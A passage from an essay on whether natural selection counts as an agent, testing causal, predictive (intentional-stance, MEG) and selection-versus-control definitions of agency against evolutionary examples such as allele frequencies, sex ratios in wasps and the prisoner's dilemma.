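$$\Pr(V \mid \mathrm{Pa}^V, \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)) = \Pr(V \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde V = \tilde v)),$$

where "do" marks an intervention. For example, the experimenter could start handing out cheese by coin toss, wherever the mouse ends up. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is *terminal* if it meets two conditions:

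- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ after such changes have removed every effect of $W$ on other object-level variables.
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ after such changes have removed every effect of $V$ on other object-level variables.

The arrow from the cheese probability is terminal because getting the cheese has no further effects in the model that could be removed. A mouse whose choices didn't affect its position would have no reason to adapt to where the cheese was. The arrow from the slipperiness of the ice isn't terminal, because the mouse would stop adapting to the ice if a coin toss determined whether it got the cheese.

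A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. All others are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through a chain. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is a chance variable.

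### Type as a decision, offspring as the utility

The same procedure applies to the population of a million A's and B's, with fitnesses of 1.1 and 1 and recurring mutation. Let $D$ be an individual's type and $U$ its number of offspring. The mechanism $\tilde D$ is the long-run frequency of the two types, and $\tilde U$ is the expected number of offspring for each type.

At first, 98.9% of the population are A's. Suppose an experimenter permanently swaps the two fitnesses. B's become the majority after 41 generations, and after 96 the share of A's is within half a percentage point of its new long-run value, 1.1%. The long-run frequency of types depends on which type reproduces better, so the algorithm draws an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$.

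If the experimenter cuts the link from type to reproduction, everyone has the same expected number of offspring. Raising or lowering that number does not affect the frequency of types, which now changes only through mutation and drift. Mutation moves the population towards half A's and half B's, halving the remaining gap about every 350 generations, and drift then typically shifts it about a percentage point either side of that split. The arrow is therefore terminal, so by the paper's definition an individual's type is a decision, its number of offspring is the utility, and there is an agent.

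The experimenter has to keep the population at a million throughout, because drift would weaken if everyone had more offspring and the population grew. The distribution of frequencies would then respond slightly to offspring numbers even with the link cut, and the arrow would no longer count as terminal.

The decline of type A after a change of climate is an uncorrected perturbation under Flint's definition, with 98.9% A's as the target, but it is the adaptation under the causal definition. These conclusions are compatible because the first concerns the share of A's and the second concerns the number of offspring.

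A reversal like this has happened in nature. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang et al., 2026) cites the moths of Manchester, for which dark coloring was an advantage during the pollution of the Industrial Revolution and a disadvantage once the air was clean. This matches only the first half of the procedure, because nobody cut the link between color and reproduction.

An arrow from offspring number to type summarizes cause and effect over many generations. Individuals have their type before they have offspring, but the types and offspring numbers in one generation determine the frequencies of types in the next. An appendix to *Discovering Agents* shows how such an arrow arises with a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several slot machines and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on which machine it picked in the first and how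 much it won. If a modeler leaves out the first round's pick and reward and then merges the two rounds into one, the model has a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy.

### Does the population meet the assumptions?

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions. The proof begins with a system that already contains agents and shows that the algorithm finds them. It doesn't show that everything the algorithm labels a decision belongs to an agent, because one of the assumptions is that only decisions have terminal arrows leading into their mechanisms. If that assumption holds for the population, then type is a decision, so anyone who denies that selection makes decisions has to treat the population as a counterexample. Kenton and colleagues note that under weaker conditions the algorithm still finds the decisions but may also produce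 false positives.

Another assumption is best response, which means that after any lasting change, each agent does whatever maximizes its expected utility. The best response here would be to have no B's, and the population comes close. At 98.9% A's, its mean fitness is only about 0.001 below the maximum. In a population of 100 with the same mutation rate and an advantage of only 0.1%, drift would matter much more, and A's would make up 54% of the population on average. If the advantage were reversed, that share would fall to 46%. Type would still count as a decision, because the algorithm only detects whether there is a response and doesn't measure how good it is.

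A population can also fail to respond when a better option exists. In the earlier two-gene model, AB has fitness 1.2 and ab has fitness 1. Suppose nearly everyone is AB and an experimenter swaps these two values. A few ab's will still not spread. They now have 1.2 times as many offspring as the others, but losses to mismatched combinations halve the number of ab's, so their numbers are multiplied by 0.6 each generation. An experimenter who tried only this swap would find no agent. But the algorithm needs only one intervention that makes a difference. If mutation keeps supplying all four combinations, cutting AB's fitness to 0.4, below the mismatched combinations' 0.5, lets ab take over.

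The model also violates the paper's background assumption that each setting of the mechanisms leads to a unique outcome, because the long-run frequency depends on where the population starts as well as on the fitnesses.

Kenton and colleagues also assume that an agent with several equally good rules always picks the same one. Drift violates this assumption. In the earlier population of 100 without mutation or fitness differences, either type is equally likely to take over if both start equally common. This can spoil the step in which the experimenter cuts the link between type and offspring numbers. If the experimenter runs one population with a high common number of offspring and another with a low one, different types will win half the time. The frequency will then seem to respond to offspring numbers even though type has no effect on them, and the population will wrongly fail the test.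 Comparing many replicate populations avoids the error, as does using a large population with recurring mutation, which reliably settles near half and half.

The share of A's converges to a long-run frequency only if conditions stay the same for long enough. If the fitnesses swapped every 20 generations, the share would eventually swing between about 28% and 72% without reaching either balance.

A later post by some of the same researchers, *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), treats adaptation as a matter of degree. It suggests using mechanism interventions on different timescales to measure how quickly and how effectively a system adapts. It contrasts a person who feels cold and puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur. It also mentions the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scheme for sorting agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience,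 planning or learning from others. One measure of effectiveness is regret, the shortfall from the best possible performance. For the A's and B's, the shortfall is 0.099 offspring per individual just after the swap and 0.001 once the population has settled. This takes 96 generations, which would last about two weeks in Lenski's flasks and more than 2,000 years in humans.

### When no variation is left

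If every individual is an A and there is no mutation, swapping the fitnesses doesn't change the long-run frequency. The A's reproduce less well than B's would, but there are no B's to replace them. The algorithm therefore draws no arrow, and the population, like the rock, does not count as an agent.

Before the swap, this population looks almost the same as the one with 98.9% A's, and its mean fitness is slightly higher. But a population that loses all its variation while adapting perfectly to its conditions is no longer an agent under this definition.

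The verdict is less clear if mutation is merely very rare. With one mutation per billion offspring, a B appears about once every thousand generations, and most new B's have no lasting descendants. On average, it would take more than 5,000 generations for a B to appear whose descendants take over. The swap does change the long-run frequency in this case, but an experiment lasting 1,000 generations would probably be too short to show it.

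### A sieve used once

Suppose a pile of pebbles, half large and half small, goes through a sieve that keeps 90% of the large ones and 30% of the small ones. Of the pebbles kept, 75% are large. If the sieve instead kept 30% of the large ones and 90% of the small ones, only 25% of the pebbles kept would be large. The share of large pebbles changes with the sieve, much as the frequency of types changed with fitness.

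The pebbles nevertheless fail the test. If $D$ is the size of a pebble in the original pile, half the pebbles are large whichever sieve is used, so there is no arrow from the sieve to their sizes. If $D$ is the size of a kept pebble, there is an arrow, but it isn't terminal. The sizes of the kept pebbles have no further effect on which pebbles the sieve keeps, so there is no link to cut, and the frequency of large pebbles still depends on the sieve.

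Sieving a new pile from the same quarry every day makes no difference, because each pile starts with half its pebbles large. But if copies of the kept pebbles restore the pile to its former size after each round, it will be 75% large before the second round and 90% large before the third. The pebbles' sizes then affect which ones are kept, which affects the sizes in later rounds. Sieving the same pebbles repeatedly without copying has a similar effect for a while, but a pile of a million would have only about three small ones left after ten rounds, so changing the sieve after that would make little difference.

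Dai and colleagues separate the two cases for a different purpose, which is to infer causes from data. They call a single round of filtering *static selection*, and their example is a political survey whose recruitment favors people with certain levels of education or income. In their model of *evolutionary selection*, an individual's traits affect whether it reproduces, and its offspring inherit the factors behind those traits. A member of the current generation exists only because all its ancestors reproduced.

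Once a third trait is taken into account, two traits that would be unrelated after static selection can still be associated after evolution, because the inherited factors behind them went through the same earlier rounds of selection. Researchers who fit a static model to such data may infer a causal link between the traits that doesn't exist.

### Thermostats, reflexes and "proper agents"

Some systems adapt only through the process that created them. If someone changes a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have designed it differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

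The paper applies the same reasoning to AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Training in a different environment would usually have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. If the policy is then frozen, it generally doesn't count, because it no longer responds to changes in what its actions do. The paper considers this an insight rather than a drawback, arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

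An organism's type, like the frozen policy, stays the same after the fitnesses swap. A type A individual's type depends on reproductive success only through the past selection that made type A common.

Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, applied this reasoning to evolution in the comments on *Discovering Agents*, a 2022 forum post by zac_kenton, the paper's first author. The researcher Ryan Carey had asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt answered that a different evolutionary history would have given humans a different reflex, and that the existing reflex therefore "reflects an agentic decision by evolution". He gave the same answer about an ant's decision to fight for its queen.

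This claim is stronger than the test supports. The test detects that the reflex would be different if natural selection had favored another one, but not whether anything considered the alternatives. A population can pass by losing individuals of one type and gaining individuals of another, as in the example of the A's and B's. Calling the result a decision is correct by the paper's definition, but it adds no information beyond the fact that the frequency responds.

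Everitt also mentioned an idea that would separate the two senses. He used "proper agents" for things that are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from the evolution, design or training that produced them. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought the ant probably wouldn't quite qualify. He described the idea as half-developed, and his comment doesn't give a formal criterion.

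A natural criterion would be to repeat the test with the creation process held fixed. The thermostat, the frozen policy and the individual A would all fail, while a mouse that learns during its lifetime would pass. The population would also pass, because reproduction and death are how it changes, not a separate process that created it. A proper agent in this sense therefore doesn't need learning or foresight, and evolution would qualify more easily than most organisms.

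### Who chooses the variables?

Carey, who had worked with Everitt on causal models of agents, objected that the definition works well only after someone has divided the variables into object-level variables and mechanisms. For a physical system, someone has to decide what counts as a policy, which of the policy's causes count as representations of the system's influence on the world, and how accurate those representations have to be. Carey doubted that these questions have objectively right answers, and concluded that the definition does more to show how hard it is to identify agents than to show how to identify them.

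Everitt agreed that the formalism depends on this division, but pointed to the appendix with the bandit algorithm, where the division follows naturally from the rounds of a repeated game. This reply works fairly well for the A's and B's. Their synchronized generations serve as rounds. Types and offspring numbers vary between individuals, and the frequencies and fitnesses persist across generations. An experimenter can also set both mechanisms directly, the frequency by replacing individuals and the fitnesses by changing the food or climate.

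Even so, the modeler has to choose the object-level variables, and the paper acknowledges that the labels depend on this choice. In its example, the blueprint for a thermometer affects how the thermometer is built, which affects whether its readings are correct. If all three variables are in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the blueprint is left out, and the utility if the readings are left out.

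Fur thickness affects body heat, which in turn affects the number of offspring. If the model includes all three variables, fur thickness is the decision, body heat is a means and the number of offspring is the utility. If the modeler leaves out the number of offspring, body heat becomes the utility.

The modeler could also add the number of grandoffspring to the model. If an experimenter then gave every individual the same number of grandoffspring, however many offspring it had, having more offspring would no longer affect the long-run frequency of types. Offspring number would become a means, and the number of grandoffspring would be the utility. The same would happen with great-grandoffspring and every later generation, so "offspring number" is the utility only in a model that merges the generations.

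A modeler can even leave the policy out of the model. In Dai and colleagues' model, every arrow runs forward in time, from inherited factors to traits and from traits to reproduction, and no variable represents a decision rule. A modeler can also describe the bandit algorithm without any arrow from rewards back to choices, as long as its rounds remain separate.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two co-authors with the original paper, treats as a weakness the earlier method's need for someone to label variables by hand as mechanisms or object-level. It also notes that the method classifies systems only as agentic or not. In the forum discussion, Everitt defended the method as a way of clarifying concepts and said that whether practical algorithms exist is "almost irrelevant". DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering when an agent is present in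 a system* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), had called the algorithms "a precise experimental process". That description is fair once someone has chosen the variables, but the experiment can't guide that choice.

### Gene, lineage or population?

If selection among the A's and B's involves an agent, the agent is neither an individual nor a version of a gene. An individual keeps the type it was born with, and a version of a gene becomes more or less common without changing into anything else.

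A lineage, meaning one individual and all its descendants, can adapt only if its members vary. Without mutation, the descendants of an A are all A's, however badly A's reproduce. If mutation introduces the other type, selection can change the shares of the two, but the lineage is then itself a population with a single founder.

The algorithm assigns decisions that share a utility to a single agent, so it can't distinguish agents that have the same utility. The paper reports this failure for a human and a robot with the same goal. Likewise, if a modeler treats each of an organism's ten genes as a separate decision, with the organism's number of offspring as the utility of all ten, the algorithm will assign all ten decisions to one agent, even if the genes are really ten agents.

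The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system consists of a critic, which predicts rewards, and an actor, which follows the critic's advice. A detailed model contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one. In the forum discussion, zac_kenton expected that leaving out detail might change the number of agents but usually not whether a model contains any, though he had no results to support this.

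The remaining candidate for the agent is the population, since the frequency of types is a property of the population. The utility, however, is the number of offspring an *individual* has. With the A's and B's this makes little difference, because the type that leaves the most offspring also gives the population its highest mean fitness. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population also passes the test for adaptation, since cooperators spread when an experimenter changes the payoffs in their favor. But under the original payoffs, selection drives the average number of offspring to its lowest possible value. If the population is a single agent with that average as its utility, this is the opposite of a best response. Treating each individual as a separate player restores best response, because defecting always gives an individual more offspring, but the individuals do not adapt, since none ever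 changes its type.

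## Agents defined by how well a goal predicts them

Daniel Dennett proposed that something counts as an agent to the extent that treating it as one helps to predict what it does. Applying this standard requires only a comparison with other ways of predicting the same behavior, whereas the causal test requires changing the rules and looking for a response.

### The intentional stance and "Mother Nature"

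Dennett calls this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. Someone who takes it assigns a system beliefs and desires, assumes the system acts rationally on them, and works out what it will do. For example, they would predict that a driver who sees an obstacle and wants to avoid a crash will brake. Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from physical laws and what a thing is made of. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes a thing is suited to some function, as an archaeologist does when inferring the shape of a hammer's missing handle from its head.

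The intentional stance can sometimes be applied without being useful. Saying that an oxygen atom bonds with hydrogen because it wants to fill its outer shell predicts hardly anything that chemistry doesn't. *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances* (von Bülow, 2014) gives this example and argues that natural selection is a similar case.

Dennett disagrees. He thinks that we need the intentional stance to understand how selection produces some behavior, even though nobody recognized the reason for it. For example, some ground-nesting birds pretend to have a broken wing, which lures predators away from their chicks. The trick works because the predator concludes that the bird is injured, but no bird has reasoned this out. Dennett asks who did recognize the reason, and answers, "Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

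Von Bülow grants that selection resembles a breeder whose only desire is for organisms that reproduce better than the rest. But the intentional stance also requires beliefs, and he argues that Mother Nature's "beliefs" play no role. A driver's beliefs matter because they can be wrong, as when he mistakes the clutch for the brake. Selection among the A's and B's depends on their actual fitnesses, not on beliefs about them that could be mistaken. Von Bülow therefore proposes a simpler "selection stance" for such processes.

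In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan traces her disagreement with Dennett to his view that the intentional stance is more basic than the design stance. On that view, we always have some freedom in interpreting nature's purposes, as we do in interpreting a person's.

### Organisms as agents and selection as an agent

Dennett's Mother Nature is an example of what Samir Okasha, in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, calls "type 2" agential thinking, which treats the process of selection as an agent. "Type 1" treats an evolved organism as an agent, as when a biologist says that a cactus grows spines in order to survive. According to Robert Wilson's review of the book, Okasha considers type 1 thinking largely justified but thinks that type 2 often overreaches and causes confusion.

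Type 1 thinking requires what Okasha calls *unity of purpose*: an organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single goal, the organism's fitness. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, explains that this is necessary because goals belong to the whole organism, while functions belong to individual traits. If the traits work against each other, each may still have a function, but the organism has no goal that explains them all.

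One of his examples is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the ant climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep is likely to eat it, allowing the fluke to complete its life cycle. The ant's foraging serves its own survival but its climbing serves the fluke, so a biologist who looked for one goal behind both would be misled.

### When genes in one organism conflict

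The conflict can also occur within an organism. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a variant of the X chromosome that destroys sperm carrying a Y, so they father only daughters. Suppose an ordinary male fathers 50 daughters and 50 sons, while a male with the variant fathers 60 daughters. The second male has 40% fewer offspring, but he passes his X chromosome to 60 offspring instead of 50. The variant can therefore spread even though it harms the fly.

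Okasha thinks that such conflict rarely prevents biologists from treating organisms as agents, because organisms have evolved ways to suppress it. One is fair meiosis, which gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of entering an egg or sperm. Wilson replies that people remain agents despite much inner conflict, and that a biologist can often redescribe a conflict so that the organism still counts as unified. For instance, when mitochondrial genes make a plant male-sterile, one could say that the plant "tolerates" them. If unity is a matter of degree, it becomes less clear when to treat the genes as agents instead of the organism.

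Selection meets this condition less well than the fly does. It spreads the sperm-killing X, and it would also spread a gene elsewhere in the genome that disabled the killer, because that gene benefits when the male has more offspring. The goal of increasing organisms' fitness would not predict the spread of the X, and the goal of spreading the X would not predict the spread of the suppressor. The goal "spread whatever leaves more copies" covers both, but it fits every case of selection and predicts nothing until someone specifies the fitnesses.

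Evolution also lacks a unified goal across species. As von Bülow points out, selection makes predators better at catching prey and prey better at escaping, and it's hard to think of a sensible goal that both changes would serve.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the choice between stances into a calculation. It leaves out the design stance and compares two kinds of description. A *device* description is a rule that gives the system's next action from its past observations and actions. An *agent* description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal and sometimes makes mistakes.

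Let $x$ be everything the system has observed and $y$ everything it has done. $M_d(y\mid x)$ is the probability of that behavior averaged over all the device descriptions, each weighted by its prior probability, and $M_g(y\mid x)$ is the same average over agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally probable beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y) = \frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

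The experiment used an object moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The possible goals were the four balloons. A device rule could use only the object's last move and the contents of the square in front of it.

| Behavior | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
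| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

The odds depend on which descriptions are allowed. In another run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The odds strongly favour the device description if an agent must keep the same goal throughout, but they favour the agent description even more strongly if agents may occasionally change their goals.

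A thermostat is a borderline agent, since "heat when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a clearer example of an agent, because its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is just to win at Go. A simple mechanism can also produce behavior that looks planned. *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles to reach their prey, and Okasha cites experiments in which a simple rule about horizontal lines in the spider's field of vision accounts for the route.

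The comparison becomes less useful if every possible computer program counts as a device and shorter programs are more probable. One of those programs takes a goal as input and computes the best action for it, so an agent description can beat the device descriptions by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest a prior that also penalizes slow programs. The advantage of describing something by its goal is then partly that it saves computation.

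### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure a degree of goal-directedness instead of the odds that something is an agent. Their question is how much better a given utility function predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. Since even a clumsy agent can have a goal, they consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible otherwise. When there is a single decision $D$, made after observing $S$, these policies have the form

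$$\pi_\beta(d\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,\mathrm E[U\mid d,s]\big)}{\sum_{d'}\exp\big(\beta\,\mathrm E[U\mid d',s]\big)}.$$

At $\beta=0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the best available option. The *maximum-entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the actual policy $\pi$ is the score of whichever $\pi_\beta$ predicts it best. In bits,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\ \mathrm E_\pi\!\left[\log_2\pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log_2\frac{1}{n}\right],$$

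where $n$ is the number of options. A mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 1 bit, the most a choice between two options allows.

Multiplying the utility by a constant doesn't affect the score, because $\beta$ adjusts to compensate. This avoids the scaling problem that arose in attempts to build utilities into optimization power. The score is also zero if the decision can't influence the utility.

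For the organism with ten genes, we can treat the genotype as the decision and the number of ones as the utility. If everyone in the population carries the same genotype, the population scores 10 bits when that genotype has ten ones, 5.3 bits when it has nine, and zero when it has five. A genotype with nine zeros and a single one also scores 5.3 bits, because under MEG consistently avoiding an outcome is as goal-directed as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that putting a minus sign on the scores of policies that do worse than chance would distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

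The score depends heavily on the choice of utility function. The population that drifted to 0110100011 has five ones and scores zero, but a utility function fitted to that genotype would again give it the full 10 bits. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals over variables other than the system's own actions. However, the score may then be misleadingly low if nobody measures the variable that matters.

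They also prove that if type affects the number of grandoffspring only through the number of offspring, the population is at least as goal-directed towards offspring as towards grandoffspring, provided that utility can be any function of the number in question. Under the causal definition, by contrast, adding grandoffspring to the model made offspring only a means to grandoffspring.

### Small policies and accidental fits

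Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to Orseau and colleagues' approach, which defines agents by how much a goal compresses their behavior. Both objections also apply to MEG.

If a system has only a few possible behaviors, a goal can't shorten the description of its behavior much. A mouse that sees cheese on one of two sides and then picks a side has four possible deterministic rules. Naming one of them takes 2 bits, so no goal could save more than that, however purposeful the mouse is. The causal test doesn't have this problem, because even a simple rule may change when its consequences change.

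A similar difficulty arises with the A's and B's. Let the decision be an individual's type and the utility be its expected number of offspring. Because there are only two options and nothing to observe, any mixture of A's and B's matches $\pi_\beta$ exactly for some $\beta$, and MEG only measures how far the population is from an even split. The long-run population, with 98.9% A's, scores 0.91 bits. The population with 1% A's, where almost everyone has the inferior type, scores 0.92 bits.

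The second objection is that a system can fit a goal by accident, as the pipe-blocking rock does. Suppose types A and B are equally fit, and drift has left a population with only A's. The score is zero because type makes no difference to reproduction. If the climate then changes so that A's would out-reproduce B's, the score rises to 1 bit, even though no individual has changed and type A was never selected for.

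MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their measure, which covers only the circumstances in which someone has observed the system. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from goals that happen to fit the observations.

### Predicting the spread of type A

The replicator equation is a device description of the running population. Given the two fitnesses and a starting share of 1%, it predicts type A's share in each of the next 97 generations, apart from small deviations due to drift.

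The goal "increase type A's share" predicts much less. Suppose A's share is 50% and an observer wants to forecast the next generation's share to the nearest tenth of a percentage point. The goal rules out a decrease but leaves about 500 possible values. The replicator equation gives 52.4%, and in a population of a million, only two or three values are likely after allowing for drift. The observer could improve the goal-based forecast by adding that the share can change only as fast as differences in reproduction allow, but calculating that speed requires the replicator equation, which already gives the forecast without the goal.

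In some populations the goal predicts the wrong result. In the two-gene model, a population that starts with 20% AB and 80% ab ends up all ab, even though AB is fitter. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection never raises mean fitness.

There is nevertheless a case in which a goal fits selection perfectly. If several types start out equally common and have constant fitnesses $w_i$, then after $t$ generations the share of type $i$ is

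$$x_i(t)=\frac{w_i^{\,t}}{\sum_j w_j^{\,t}}=\frac{\exp(t\ln w_i)}{\sum_j\exp(t\ln w_j)}.$$

This is the formula for $\pi_\beta$, with the logarithm of fitness as the utility and $\beta=t$. For example, three types with fitnesses of 1, 1.1 and 1.21 have shares of 9.7%, 25.1% and 65.2% after ten generations, when the population's MEG is 0.36 bits and still rising. But $\beta$, which is supposed to represent competence, is the number of generations that have passed. The intentional description works because it is the replicator equation in different notation.

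### Sex ratios under local mate competition

In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, a response to Okasha's book, Gardner (2019) criticizes Okasha for asking whether the concept describes organisms accurately. Gardner thinks the important question is whether it generates testable predictions. Biologists can predict differences between individuals or species by treating organisms as fitness maximizers, without assuming that any trait is exactly optimal.

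A classic example is W. D. Hamilton's 1967 analysis of sex ratios. Suppose $n$ females lay equal numbers of eggs at the same site. Their offspring mate there, and then only the daughters leave. When few mothers share a site, a female's sons compete mostly with each other for mates, so extra sons add little to her success.

Suppose that two females lay 20 eggs each, half of them sons. Each has 10 daughters, and her sons father the offspring of 10 of the 20 daughters at the site, which makes 20 shares in the next generation. If one female switches to 5 sons and 15 daughters, her sons get a third of the matings with 25 daughters, and her total rises to 23.3. Once both females produce 5 sons, each has a total of 30, and neither can gain by changing her own ratio. In general, the proportion of sons at which no mother can do better is

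$$s^*=\frac{n-1}{2n}.$$

The predicted share of sons is 25% for two females, 37.5% for four and 45% for ten, and it approaches half as the number of females grows. For a single female it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to fertilize her daughters.

The parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* fits these assumptions well. It lays its eggs in fly pupae, and the males, which can't fly, mate close to where they emerge. John Werren's experiments in the early 1980s, and many later ones, found that when a female lays alone, only around one in ten of her offspring are sons, and that the proportion of sons rises as more females lay together.

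The calculation doesn't require knowing which genes influence the sex ratio, or how many there are, but it does depend somewhat on how inheritance works. In wasps, males develop from unfertilized eggs, and inbreeding makes mothers more closely related to their daughters than to their sons. For two females, this lowers the predicted proportion of sons from 25% to 21%.

A single goal here predicts the sex ratio for each number of females, so the objection about small policies has less force. The measurements also favor treating each mother, rather than all the wasps at a site, as an agent. If the wasps at a site behaved as one agent trying to send out as many mated daughters as possible, they would produce very few sons however many mothers there were, but the proportion of sons rises with the number of mothers.

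Gardner argues that Fisher's theorem supports the same choice because it identifies the individual organism as the agent and fitness as its goal. He does not treat the theorem as evidence that organisms are perfectly adapted. When relatives interact, the goal becomes inclusive fitness. A group qualifies as an agent only if selection within it is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones. The successful prediction therefore supports type 1 thinking and gives no reason to treat selection itself as an agent.

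### Dependence on the observer's frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on the frame of reference. It starts from a standard definition, which requires an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, to be the source of its own actions, to have goals and to adapt. It argues that whether a system meets each condition depends on choices that facts about the system don't settle, such as where to draw its boundary and what counts as a goal. A thermostat can therefore be an agent in one frame and not in another. Abel and colleagues expect other definitions of agency to be frame-dependent too.

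*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, from later in 2025, reaches a similar conclusion about goals. It criticizes MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that looking for goals in a system's internal states doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as a goal. It recommends simulating many interacting agents to study how goal-directed behavior emerges.

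The examples in this section support much of this. The genotype 0110100011 scores zero or 10 bits depending on which utility functions the observer allows, and the object that changed direction counts as a device or an agent depending on whether the observer allows goals to change. But once an observer has fixed these choices, the score follows from the behavior, and other observers can check it. Some frames can also give better predictions than others. An observer who had never heard of the replicator equation might usefully think of the population as trying to make type A more common, but would make better forecasts after learning the equation. No comparable change of frame makes the mother wasp's goal redundant as long as nobody knows the genes involved.

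## How selection differs from control

A thermostat and a program that searches for good designs can both look goal-directed, but they work differently. In *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that people use the word "optimizer" for two kinds of process that they should distinguish. *Search-type selection*, which Demski calls selection, tries out explicit options and keeps the better ones. *Control* uses feedback to steer one actual course of events. Demski relied on examples instead of formal definitions, and of those examples, natural selection fits his criteria worst.

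### Simulated annealing and a thermostat

Demski's standard example of search-type selection is simulated annealing, a search algorithm. To find the organism with the most ones among its ten genes, it would start from some genotype and repeatedly propose changing one gene. It would accept every improvement, and also some changes for the worse to avoid getting stuck. The chance of accepting the loss of a one is $e^{-1/T}$, where $T$ is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. This chance falls from 37% at $T=1$ to below 1% at $T=0.2$. When the program stops, it outputs one genotype.

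This process has four features that Demski considers typical of search-type selection:

- It can try any option, here any of the 1,024 genotypes.
- It gets direct feedback on how good each option is.
- Trying one option doesn't change how good the others are.
- Only the final output matters, so a bad genotype along the way costs nothing but computing time.

A thermostat has hardly any of these features. On a cold night it turns the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room warms up. It can't leave the heater off until midnight, measure how cold the room gets, and then return to the start of the night to try something else. Each switch affects what happens next, because a cold room takes time to warm up, and the people in the room care about every hour. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which also gets only one flight. *Control vs Selection*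 (2024) contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport someone to any point in space and back, who could then find the target by search-type selection.

Demski thinks this makes control's success harder to measure. The annealing program chooses from a list, so an observer can compare its output with a random choice from that list. A genotype with nine ones scores 6.5 bits of optimization power. For the thermostat, the observer has to decide what the room's temperature would have been without it. Suppose the thermostat keeps the room within half a degree of 20 degrees. If the alternative is a faulty heater that leaves the room anywhere between 10 and 30 degrees with equal probability, the thermostat scores 4.3 bits. If the alternative is no heating on a freezing night, the room would never get near 20 degrees, and the score is infinite.

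The contrast is a matter of degree, since the score for nine ones fell to 0.44 bits when the baseline included biased mutation. Still, unlike a room, a search program comes with a written list of options.

### Natural selection against the four features

Demski calls evolution by natural selection "obviously a selection process". A commenter on *Selection vs Control* found that it clearly had only one of the four features, direct feedback. Another commenter argued that it has most of the characteristics of control, because its feedback is noisy, it can't go back, and most options are out of its reach.

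In Demski's account, a selection process can try any option, whereas natural selection can only modify genotypes that already exist. From a genotype of ten zeros, a single mutation can reach only ten of the other 1,023. Demski anticipated this objection. He notes that simulated annealing also takes small steps, and he counts every option as available to a search, even if the search happens to look only at nearby ones. This defence works better for annealing than for evolution, because a programmer can restart the program from any genotype, and the program can pass through bad genotypes on its way to good ones. Members of a lineage have to survive and reproduce with every genotype on the path. In the two-gene model, getting from ab to AB one mutation at a time means passing through a mismatched combination that has half as many offspring as ab.

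**Feedback on each option.** Organisms with better genotypes tend to leave more offspring, but a single trial is poor evidence of quality because a lone A often leaves none by chance. However, noise in the feedback can't be the difference between selection and control. Demski points out that stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for training neural networks, counts as search-type selection even though it gets only imperfect feedback. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.

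Types A and B meet the condition that the other options stay unchanged, because a B has one offspring on average no matter how common A's are. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet it, because everyone's payoff falls as defectors spread. The commenter who checked the four features thought it was normal in nature for payoffs to depend on how common each type is, since organisms make up much of each other's environment.

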